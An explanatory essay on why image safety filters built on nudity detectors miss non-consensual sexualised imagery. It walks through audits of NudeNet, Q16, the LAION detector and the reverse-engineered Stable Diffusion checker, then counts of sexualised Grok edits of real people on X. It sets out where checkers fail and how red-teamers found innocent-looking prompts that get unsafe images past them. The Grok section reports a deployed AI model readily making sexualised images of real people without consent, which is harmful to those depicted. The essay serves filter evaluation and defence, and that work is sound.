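# Safety filters that measure a narrow proxy while the unwanted behaviour persists

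## What a filter is meant to prevent and what it measures

A safety filter is software that screens the requests people send to a generative AI system, or its output, and blocks what breaks a rule. Image generators have filters against sexual and violent pictures, and companies run similar software on chatbot answers and reader comments to catch abusive text. Most of these filters compute a number from a piece of text or an image, and refuse the request or withhold the result if the number passes some limit. The number tracks something a computer can detect, such as exposed skin or a rude word. The harm people worry about is usually something else, and it can continue in forms that leave the number low.

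A filter that uses a perfectly accurate nudity detector can still allow sexualised pictures of people who never agreed to them. For example, a man might give an image generator a photograph of a woman he works with and get back a picture of her in a costume and a sexual pose, with no more skin showing than before. The detector correctly scores the picture as not nude, so the filter lets it through.

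Researchers call such pictures non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, or NSII. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) defines NSII as AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. The definition does not require nudity, and the paper's cases from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, include edits that removed no clothing.

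### From a concept to a threshold

Political scientists and psychologists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, because many of the things they want to measure, such as democracy, intelligence and depression, can't be measured directly. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a scheme for it in *Measurement Validity* (2002), and Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapt that scheme to generative AI in *Position* (2025).

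Measurement starts from a background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a term like "unsafe sexual content". Someone then has to narrow it to an explicit definition of the thing to measure, which psychologists call a construct, such as "sexualised depiction of a real person without consent". Operationalisation turns the construct into something a system can score. For a filter, that usually means writing guidelines for annotators, labelling examples and training a classifier on them. The classifier scores each new picture, and the filter blocks pictures that score above a threshold.

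Turning a concept into a construct takes more work than a one-line definition suggests. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. Before building a classifier, one has to choose the groups, use linguistics and psychology to identify the patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then decide how to combine those patterns, for instance by counting each one and adding the counts. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes writing the result as patterns with slots, each of which takes one of a set of values. A specification of NSII in that format might have slots for whether the person is real, whether they consented, and what makes the picture sexual. Nudity would be one possible value of the last slot, and a nudity detector does not determine whether the person is real or consented.

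Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. That makes complaints about a filter hard to settle. Suppose the woman in the costume picture complains, and the company's written rule is just "no NSFW images". (NSFW, "not safe for work", is a loose label for sexual and sometimes violent content.) Nobody can then tell whether the detector failed or the rule never covered her case. Adcock and Collier wanted researchers to keep arguments about a concept separate from arguments about its measurement. Wallach and colleagues add a practical reason to do so, which is that people affected by a filter can dispute a written definition, but few of them can dispute a trained classifier.

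The usual substitute for the construct is a proxy, a feature that can be measured. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives examples from outside AI safety, including income as a proxy for social standing and arrests as a proxy for crimes. Another example comes from American programmes that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. To find the patients with the greatest needs, the programmes' models predicted who would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs than other patients with the same needs, so predicting costs more accurately would not have helped them. Only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black.

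The threshold adds another difficulty because a score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability but often isn't one. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a widely used Google tool that scores text for toxicity. The tool's scores don't correspond to how severe a comment is or how many annotators would object to it, and researchers chose their cut-offs study by study, often without reporting them.

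### Too narrow and too broad

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that it measures what it is meant to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test. On that view, a nudity detector's score can be excellent evidence that a picture shows a naked body but poor evidence that somebody has been wronged.

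Messick named two main threats. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the measure leaves out part of the construct, as a nudity score does with the costume picture. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example, the Beck Depression Inventory, which is a standard questionnaire. A 1982 review found that it covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in use, partly covered two more, and omitted agitation. A patient whose depression shows mainly as agitation will score too low, even if he answers carefully.

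The opposite threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where the measure is too broad and responds to things outside the construct. For example, a photograph in a dermatology textbook raises a nudity score even though it sexualises nobody. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so finding one in a filter is expected, and its size matters more than its presence. Jacobs and Wallach likewise treat validity as a matter of degree.

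Messick calls what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". The answer depends on which harm the filter is meant to prevent, and nudity is a proxy for at least four. If the filter is meant to keep naked bodies off a classroom screen, it should arguably catch the dermatology photograph.

### Four harms and the information each requires

Nudity works best as a proxy for unwanted exposure to explicit material, which happens when someone sees a sexual picture they did not want to see, or when a child sees one. Most of the information needed to identify this harm is in the image. The rest is about the viewer, because an adult who asked for the picture has not been harmed in this way.

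Sexualisation depends on pose, framing, clothing and emphasis, and in an edited photograph it also depends on what changed. The costume picture looks much worse beside the original than alone. People also disagree about where sexualisation begins. Three of the researchers in Fontana and colleagues' study independently labelled 200 conversations. Their agreement was substantial but well short of complete, and they sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate at all, or whether an edit had made it more intimate.

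An intimate depiction is non-consensual only if it shows a real person who has not agreed to it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the person must also be identifiable, and that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated face must resemble someone to count. Consent is even harder to establish, because the image does not show whether the person agreed. Fontana and colleagues tried to infer consent from users' wording. In 57 of their 1,526 confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the photograph, and in the other 1,469 the user wrote about someone else. They could not verify either kind of claim, and they call the wording a proxy.

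Age is the deciding fact for sexual abuse material depicting children. Consent is irrelevant, as Mai and colleagues note, and some legal definitions don't require a real child, so the questions about identity that settle an adult case may not arise. A detector that reports only exposed skin gives no information about age.

One score therefore serves as a proxy for facts about a viewer, an edit, an agreement and someone's age. A nude picture can involve several of these harms or none.

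### Where filters sit

The point at which a filter acts limits which of these facts it can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an image generator with filters at most of the possible points. Classifiers screen the training data for explicit material. A language model checks each request against policy before the image model runs. Another model then checks the text together with any uploaded pictures, and also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

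*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives a formula for the common design of simpler request filters. The filter converts the request into a list of numbers called an embedding, compares it with the embedding of each entry in a fixed list of unsafe prompts, and discards the request if its distance from any of them is below a threshold τ. What the filter treats as unsafe therefore depends on which prompts the compiler of the list thought to include.

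An output filter, or safety checker, classifies the finished picture. Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, came with one. The advantage of such a filter is that it checks what the model actually produced. But it has no information about how the person looked before the edit unless it also receives the uploaded photograph.

Filters on training data act long before a model has users or victims. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large open collection of captioned images, used several NSFW detectors and removed the 1.19 million images that at least one of them flagged. Such filtering does not guarantee that a model trained on the remaining images will be safe. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image model on collections that differed in their share of unsafe images. When the collection excluded every image that any of four classifiers flagged,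 the rate of unsafe generation was still 13.6%.

Developers can also build the detector into training. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, look for signs of NSFW content while an image is still forming and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some results over others, to steer generation towards a safe image. Because the reward depends on the detector, it doesn't account for unsafe content that the detector misses.

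### Recall, precision and coverage

A detector's recall is the share of truly positive cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, and the rule in *MONET* that a flag from any one detector suffices has the same effect.

In Fontana and colleagues' screening, the model flagged 2,643 conversations as NSII, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, a precision of about 58%. Recall was above 98% on 200 conversations that people had labelled, but it is probably lower across the whole collection. Half of those 200 were flagged conversations, whereas the model had flagged only about one in nineteen overall, so each miss in the unflagged half represents many more in the collection.

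Both numbers depend on what counts as a positive. A nudity detector has one recall for nude images, which its makers can test and report, and another for NSII, which they may never have measured. Coverage, the share of harmful cases that show the proxy feature (here nudity), connects the two.

To see how, divide the harmful images into those with nudity and those without. Let c be the coverage, so that a fraction c of harmful images contain nudity and a fraction 1 − c do not. The filter flags a share r1 of the harmful images with nudity and a share r0 of the harmful images without it. Adding the two contributions gives

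recall on the harm = c·r1 + (1 − c)·r0

As an invented example, let c = 0.42, r1 = 0.95 and r0 = 0.02. Recall on the harm is then 0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.02, or about 0.41. If the detector caught every nude image and r0 stayed the same, recall would rise only to about 0.43. If the detector made no errors at all, recall would be slightly lower than that, at 0.42, because it would no longer flag the few clothed images it had been catching by mistake.

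Precision suffers as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 images in a batch of 100,000 are NSII, that 5% of the remaining 99,000 show harmless nudity, and that the detector flags harmless pictures at the same rates as harmful ones. It flags about 7,000 images. The results depend entirely on the question one asks of them:

| What counts as positive | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
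| A nude image | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NSII | 0.41 | 0.06 |

A developer who tests only for nudity sees only the upper row, where the filter does reasonably well. In the lower row, the low recall measures underrepresentation, and most of the low precision comes from irrelevant variance.

This differs from ordinary classification error, and the example lets us count both. The filter misses about 589 of the 1,000 NSII images. In 21 of these, the detector missed nudity that was present, an error that more training examples or a better model might correct. The other 568 or so showed no nudity, and the detector scored them correctly. Running several nudity detectors together, as *MONET* did with its NSFW detectors, can catch some of the 21 but few of the 568.

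Lowering the threshold would not help much either. To reach a recall of 0.80 on the harm, the filter would have to flag about two thirds of the clothed NSII. A score that responds only to nudity is nearly the same for those pictures as for ordinary photographs of clothed people, so the filter would also block roughly two thirds of the ordinary photographs.

The same caution applies to tests that use a whole content policy as the standard. OpenAI tested its system on sexual requests written to produce violations. The system blocked the result for 89.1% of them, produced a safe image for 10.4%, and let a violating image through for 0.52%. By that count, the filters stopped more than 99% of the unsafe attempts. But OpenAI used automated labels to identify unsafe images, so a harmful image outside the labels' definition would have counted as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may contain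 errors, and reports that it has shifted its evaluations from matching a content taxonomy towards measuring harm in real use.

The detector's maker controls every term in the formula except coverage, c, which depends on what people choose to produce. Coverage falls if users respond to a nudity filter by turning to sexualised pictures without nudity, a shift known as displacement. If c falls to 0.20 and the detector is unchanged, recall on the harm drops from 0.41 to about 0.21, while recall on nude images stays at 0.95.

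## How image safety checkers decide, and what audits of them found

The detector and numbers in that example were invented. Some real checkers search for particular body parts, and others are trained to reproduce the judgements of the people who labelled their training pictures. The checker that came with Stable Diffusion compared each picture with a short list of words, while newer ones use a model that can interpret images to answer a written question about the picture. Each design contains its own definition of harm, which developers rarely write down.

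Most audits report harm outside a checker's definition together with errors of detection inside it, but their published numbers often allow a rough separation.

### Detectors of exposed body parts

NudeNet is a small, freely available program that researchers have used for years to find nudity in images. Its detector draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label, such as "buttocks exposed", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program chooses which labels count as unsafe and how high the score must be.

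Those two choices define harm, and they vary between papers. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence for image generators, counts nine labels as unsafe: exposed female or male genitals, female or male breasts, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits and belly. Any one of them scoring above 0.5 is enough, so a picture of a barefoot man on a beach can count as unsafe. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers image generators away from chosen content, uses the same labels with a threshold of 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower thresholds. A picture that scores 0.7 would therefore count as unsafe in only the first two papers.

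None of the nine labels covers pose, what an edit changed, or who the person is. The costume picture from the previous section could set off this detector only by accident, for instance if the woman's feet were bare.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pictures

A trained classifier's definition of harm comes from its training pictures and the judgement of whoever labelled them, rather than from a list of body parts. NudeNet includes such a classifier as well as its detector. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) report that NudeNet's developers trained the classifier on roughly 160,000 pictures labelled by software rather than people.

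*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes a network that scores each picture on five categories: porn, hentai (explicit Japanese-style drawings), sexy, drawings and neutral. In the set-up tested, a picture counts as NSFW only if its porn score exceeds 0.7, so a picture that scores high only on "sexy" passes.

Many other classifiers build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into embeddings and places each picture close to captions that fit it. LAION, an organisation that publishes large image collections, made a detector that feeds a picture's CLIP embedding into a small network that outputs one NSFW score. LAION trained the network on about 242,000 images.

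Q16 also uses CLIP embeddings, but with different labels. Its developers took photographs that people had rated for how moral the content seemed, and kept those with clearly high or low ratings. Q16 classifies a new picture as inappropriate if its embedding is closer to a vector learned from the immoral photographs than to one learned from the moral ones. Qu and colleagues found that the definitions behind the ratings included harm, inequality, degradation and deception, and concluded that Q16 does not cover sexual content.

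### The Stable Diffusion checker of 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. Its safety checker's code was public but undocumented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out how the checker operated.

The image model first generates a picture from the user's request. Before the user sees the picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding e. The checker then compares e with 17 fixed vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which is the CLIP embedding of a word or phrase for something unwanted. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is higher when they point in more similar directions:

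cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold tᵢ. If cos(e, cᵢ) exceeds tᵢ for any concept, the checker replaces the picture with a black image.

The checker also compares e with three "special care" vectors. If the picture is close to any of these, all 17 thresholds drop by an amount δ, so the test becomes cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ − δ and the checker blocks more readily.

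The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them, later explaining that they had wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched the vectors. All 17 concepts were sexual, and the researchers identified 15 of them exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

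The checker therefore did not block violence or gore, and Rando and colleagues confirmed that such pictures passed. A more accurate version of CLIP would not have closed this gap in the definition, because the list contained no vector for violence to compare a picture with. The three special-care concepts all refer to children, but they only made the checker stricter about the 17 sexual concepts, so they did not help block violent depictions of children.

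The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked eight. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts for reasons unrelated to how explicit they are, an example of what Messick called irrelevant variance. The test found this fault in only 15 pictures of one man, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

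### Vision-language models with a written question

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in words. A developer can use one as a checker by asking it whether the picture is safe. The question can include the definition of harm, so people can read it.

Qu and colleagues tested how much the wording of the prompt affects how well OpenAI's GPT-4V identifies unsafe images. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 was 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe or unsafe. It rose to 0.68 when they added a definition of unsafe content, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to set its own definition aside. So the model has its own definition of unsafe content, which differs somewhat from the written one.

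Several companies and universities have since trained vision-language models specifically for this job, including Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the academic model LlavaGuard. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes another, Meta's Llama Guard 4, which accepts text and pictures together.

The larger models are much slower than small classifiers. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several checkers on the same graphics card. A small classifier from the company Falconsai took about 7 milliseconds per picture, ShieldGemma 2 took 1.1 seconds and LlavaGuard took 4.1 seconds. A service that handles millions of pictures a day therefore has a reason to prefer the small classifier, or to use it first and send only doubtful cases to a larger model.

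### Which checkers are in use in 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell what runs inside commercial image generators. Panchal and colleagues write that large moderation systems usually chain several specialised models, and that their owners don't document them. OpenAI, for example, says in its system card that a model checks each finished image, but that alone doesn't show what the model counts as sexual.

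More is public about the filters used for open datasets and in research. *MONET* filtered its image collection with the Falconsai classifier, one from the dating-app company Bumble, and an internal one. *InGuard* (2026), which tests safeguards on five openly released generators, treats a text classifier on the request plus an image classifier on the output as the conventional setup. NudeNet and Q16 are now used mainly for measurement in research papers. *SHIFT* counts a picture as inappropriate if either of them flags it, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* still reports both but calls them "legacy detectors". The Stable Diffusion checker also still appears in comparisons, and it did poorly in one from 2026, discussed below.

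### What each checker covers

Qu and colleagues tested eight checkers on the same set of pictures. They used 158 keywords to search a LAION web collection and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The keywords covered 11 categories from the content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Two of the researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify, and a third settled disagreements. After they dropped the unclassifiable pictures, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

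They then read each classifier's documentation and training data to find out which categories it was meant to cover, and scored it only on those. They assumed that the vision-language models covered every category. The table gives F1 scores for six of the checkers, with a dash for any category the checker wasn't meant to cover. MultiHeaded is a CLIP-based classifier with separate outputs for five kinds of content.

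| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion checker | LAION detector | NudeNet | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.75 | – | – | – | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.43 | – | – | – | 0.74 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.29 | – | – | – | 0.42 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | – | – | 0.45 | – | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | – | – | – | – | 0.59 |
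| Illegal activity | 0.57 | – | – | – | – | 0.78 |
| Deception | 0.65 | – | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Political | 0.48 | 0.60 | – | – | – | 0.78 |
| Health | 0.50 | – | – | – | – | 0.49 |
| Spam | – | – | – | – | – | 0.54 |

A dash marks a category outside the checker's definition of unsafe content. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker each cover one of the 11 categories, so a developer who installed either as a general safety filter would have no protection in the other ten. The numbers reflect detection errors within a category that the checker is supposed to cover.

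Some of those errors reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement among careful people who had read the same definitions, so a different trio of annotators would have given some of the "misclassified" pictures the same label as the classifier. The policy behind the categories is also broader than most people's idea of harm. It lists protests under political content and the treatment of diseases under health, so a low score in those categories is weak evidence that a checker lets anything harmful through.

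Qu and colleagues stress how uneven the scores are across categories. Averaged over all the checkers that cover a category, including two further vision-language models, F1 is close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures, but about 0.50 for self-harm, 0.43 for harassment and 0.35 for hate. Comparing these scores is not entirely fair, because F1 depends on how many of the test pictures are unsafe, and 65% were unsafe in the sexual category but only 16% in the hate category. A program that flagged every picture would score 0.28 on hate and 0.79 on sexual content, the same as the Stable Diffusion checker's score on sexual content.

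The error rates for hate are more informative. GPT-4V caught 86% of the hateful pictures but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Q16 caught 69% and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. If the hate category had contained the same proportion of unsafe pictures as the sexual category, those error rates would have given F1 scores of about 0.82 and 0.78. Much of the apparent gap between the sexual and hate scores, at least for these two checkers, therefore comes from the make-up of the test. GPT-4V's main problem with hate was false alarms, but a developer who saw only the score of 0.42 might easily assume it was missing hateful pictures.

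Qu and colleagues also found that several classifiers did worse on AI-generated images than on real ones. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.73 and the LAION detector's from 0.78 to 0.68. Part of the fall again reflects the mix, since a smaller share of the generated images were unsafe. But the F1 of MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, rose from 0.69 to 0.82, which suggests that the training images matter too. This is a detection problem, and more suitable training data should help.

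The table has no row for NSII. The policy defines sexual content as nudity, sexual acts, sexual services, or other material meant to arouse. An annotator might well have labelled the costume picture sexual because of its pose, but would have given it the same label whether or not the woman had agreed to the picture.

### Newer checkers on the same sexual pictures

Panchal and colleagues reran the sexual part of the benchmark in 2026, with 1,054 pictures and newer checkers. They work for a company that sells a child-safety filter, and its product ranked first, so the ranking deserves some caution. The results for the other checkers are still useful, because anyone can download those checkers and repeat the test.

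The Falconsai classifier had a precision of 91% but missed more than 59% of the unsafe pictures. Its definition of NSFW could be narrower than the benchmark's, which includes suggestive poses and cartoon nudity. A threshold that is too high would produce the same pattern, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, *MONET*'s decision to combine this classifier with two others seems sensible.

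Freepik's classifier reached 77% accuracy and LlavaGuard 80%. ShieldGemma 2 reached 65%, the same as a program that flags everything. The model's developers had reported an F1 of 64% on this category, but Panchal and colleagues measured an F1 of 77% and suggest that a different threshold, question or selection of pictures might explain the difference. The same model's scores differed by 13 points on what should be the same benchmark, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between checkers.

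Panchal and colleagues also looked at 44 pictures in which the problem lay mainly in text within the image, such as a sexual invitation written across an ordinary photograph. Only 25 of the pictures were unsafe, and of these LlavaGuard caught 56% and ShieldGemma 2 caught 84%. Panchal and colleagues left NudeNet and the small classifiers out of this test because those checkers cannot interpret text, so such pictures fall outside what they define as unsafe.

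### The same requests with two different filters

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators with 6,432 risky requests in 14 categories. It ran one of them, an early version of Stable Diffusion, with several filters in turn. Because only the filter changed, the effect of its definition of unsafe content is easier to see. A request counted as successful if at least one of two pictures got through and contained the risky content. A vision-language model judged the pictures using a written description of what was risky about each request, and was right about 92% of the time.

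The table shows the share of requests that succeeded with no filter, with the LAION detector and with Q16.

| Content requested | No filter | LAION detector | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Borderline pornography | 92.3% | 10.9% | 83.7% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 83.7% | 25.0% |
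| Political figures | 91.4% | 91.2% | 75.7% |

The LAION detector stops most pornography but has almost no effect on blood, while Q16 stops most of the blood and little of the pornography. Each filter mostly blocks what its developers trained it to recognise, so neither is malfunctioning. Each also makes some errors on the content it was trained to recognise. For example, about one in six requests for explicit pornography still gets past the LAION detector, though that figure may include some mistakes by the model that did the judging.

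Combining filters can narrow gaps of this kind. With both image filters and two filters on the wording of requests, the average success rate across all 14 kinds of content fell from 79% to 9%. This probably overstates the benefit, because Zhang and colleagues compiled one of the request filters, a keyword list, specifically for the categories in their test.

### How much the Stable Diffusion checker misses

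Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public contest to find innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five trained raters judged each of about 1,500 submitted pictures, and a picture counted as safe only if at least three raters called it safe. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 40% of the unsafe pictures. It rarely flagged a safe one, and its precision works out at about 96%.

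Quaye and colleagues note that the checker concentrates on sexual content and will probably miss violence and stereotypes, but their figures show that this focus can't explain all of its misses. Roughly 1,070 of the pictures were unsafe, and around 795 of those were sexual. The checker flagged about 430 of the unsafe pictures. Even if all 430 were sexual, it would still have missed about 365 sexual pictures, more than half of its roughly 640 misses.

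Quaye and colleagues also tested seven proprietary image classifiers, each trained on a specific harm. Together these caught 99.5% of the unsafe sexual pictures, which suggests those pictures were not especially hard to recognise. They caught only 59% of the unsafe violent pictures and 30% of the unsafe hateful ones, although the last figure is based on just ten pictures. Since the group included classifiers for violence, the violent pictures it missed look like detection errors.

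The 40% is best read as recall on difficult cases, and checkers would probably do better in ordinary use. Contest participants were searching for failures, and their generators already had some filtering, which may have kept some of the easiest pictures to catch out of the collection.

The comparison mentioned earlier, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), used more ordinary material. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 AI-generated pictures as safe or unsafe, counting sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political content as unsafe. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with them on 59.0% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and a moderation service called Moderation API on 89.2%. Agreement includes safe pictures that a checker correctly lets through, so these figures aren't recall and can't be compared with the 40%. The ranking does match how broadly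 the checkers define unsafe content, since the Stable Diffusion checker covers one of the five kinds and MultiHeaded covers all five.

Leng and colleagues also ran an NSFW detector over the output of seven newer generators and used Moderation API to judge the pictures that passed. For one generator and one set of requests, filtering reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 47% to 27%. On the same requests, between 20% and 55% of the pictures from each generator were still unsafe after filtering. The requests covered all five kinds of content and the results are not split by kind, so we can't tell how many of the remaining unsafe pictures the detector missed and how many it was never meant to catch.

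### False alarms on ordinary photographs

Leu and colleagues tested checkers only on harmless pictures, so every flag counted as a false positive. They ran the five-category network, the LAION detector and the Stable Diffusion checker on three sets of between 11,000 and 12,000 photographs each. One set contained no people. The other two came from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a standard research collection.

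The LAION detector flagged one of the 11,685 photographs without people (0.009%) and 7.5% of the Conceptual Captions photographs. The Stable Diffusion checker's rate rose from 1.1% on the first set to 4.7% on the second, and the five-category network's rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

These sets differ in more than whether they show people. MSCOCO also shows people, but its rates were much lower than those on Conceptual Captions, at 2.1% for the LAION detector and 1.2% for the Stable Diffusion checker. Leu and colleagues suggest that Conceptual Captions may contain more pictures that resemble NSFW material, because its makers were less selective. Some of the false positives there may be borderline cases.

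All three checkers flagged photographs of women more often than photographs of men. On Conceptual Captions, the LAION detector flagged 18.5% of the photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men. On MSCOCO, it flagged 5.1% and 0.8%. The gaps for the other two checkers were much smaller, and the Stable Diffusion checker's gap on MSCOCO was close to zero. Most of the flagged photographs of women showed everyday activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera.

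Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and measured how the LAION detector's score changed. Covering women's faces usually changed it most. In one photograph, the score depended on a woman's face even though a man with far more bare skin stood next to her. This is irrelevant variance, and it goes further than the dermatology example in the previous section, where the detector at least responded to real nudity. A checker like this could allow the costume picture and still block an ordinary portrait of the same woman.

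The same method found that sausages, bananas and doughnuts trigger the Stable Diffusion checker, presumably because their shapes bring a picture closer to one of the 17 sexual concepts. The checker's false-positive rate was highest for pictures of children, at 9.1%, compared with 4.0% for adults. The special-care rule would tend to raise the rate for children, since it lowers the thresholds for pictures that resemble the child-related concepts, but Leu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

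The researchers could not measure how many unsafe pictures the three checkers missed, because they could not find a reliable collection of labelled NSFW pictures and had ethical objections to downloading and keeping such material. Without the miss rate, a low false-positive rate is hard to interpret, because a checker that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. The five-category network raised the fewest false alarms on Conceptual Captions and MSCOCO, but it may be either the best of the three or just the most permissive.

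## Sexualised images without nudity on Grok

Audits like these use pictures that researchers selected, so they reveal little about what people try to make on a working service. Most services keep their users' requests private, but anyone on X can tag the Grok chatbot's account, @Grok, in a post, and the account replies publicly, including with pictures. In the winter of 2025–26 many people used it to make sexualised pictures of others, and several groups outside the company counted the results.

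### From the editing feature to the January restrictions

At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website that let users generate adult content, including full nudity. On X, meanwhile, more and more users asked @Grok to undress people in photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that these requests escalated throughout December.

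Late that month Musk announced a one-click feature for editing pictures posted on X. On 31 December he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. @Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised images, so users did not have to get around any safeguard.

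Around 9 January, X took the first of two steps in response, limiting image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Verified users made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards.

The second step came on 14 January. X announced measures to stop @Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. The rules differed between tagging @Grok and opening the Grok tab inside X (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down*). None of this applied to Grok's separate app and website.

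The new rule tracked the harm more closely than a nudity filter would have, because it applied to images of clothed people and depended on whether the person was real. But it still used clothing as a proxy, and its wording includes nothing about pose or consent. It might not cover the costume picture if read strictly.

### What the first counts measured

The best-known figure from the episode, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a campaign group that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, or 190 a minute.

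An image counted as sexualised if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it depicted sexual fluids. Nudity was not required, so an adult in an ordinary swimsuit counted. The researchers did not collect the requests or the original photographs, and they acknowledge that they therefore could not tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sialised, or whether there was an original at all. An unknown share of the 3 million images was NSII.

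Sampling error is less than one percentage point in a sample of 20,000 images, so it barely affects the total. It matters more for the Center's estimate that about 23,000 of the images depicted children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction.

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to look for sexualised images of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of @Grok's images qualified, or 1.8 million over nine days. The Center's 3 million included men and children, used a broader definition and covered two more days, so both estimates could be right. Bloomberg reported a third count in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which used a different category and found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive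 or nudifying" images an hour over a single day.

For AI Forensics' first report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud used a Google vision model to classify each image by a few criteria, including whether it showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model put 53% of the images in this category, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The category is narrower than the Center's in one respect, because it excludes fully dressed people in sexual poses. Like the Center's, it includes people who were happy to be shown that way.

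### The fall in January

When AI Forensics repeated the measurement on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with minimal attire had dropped below 10%. The group took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards.

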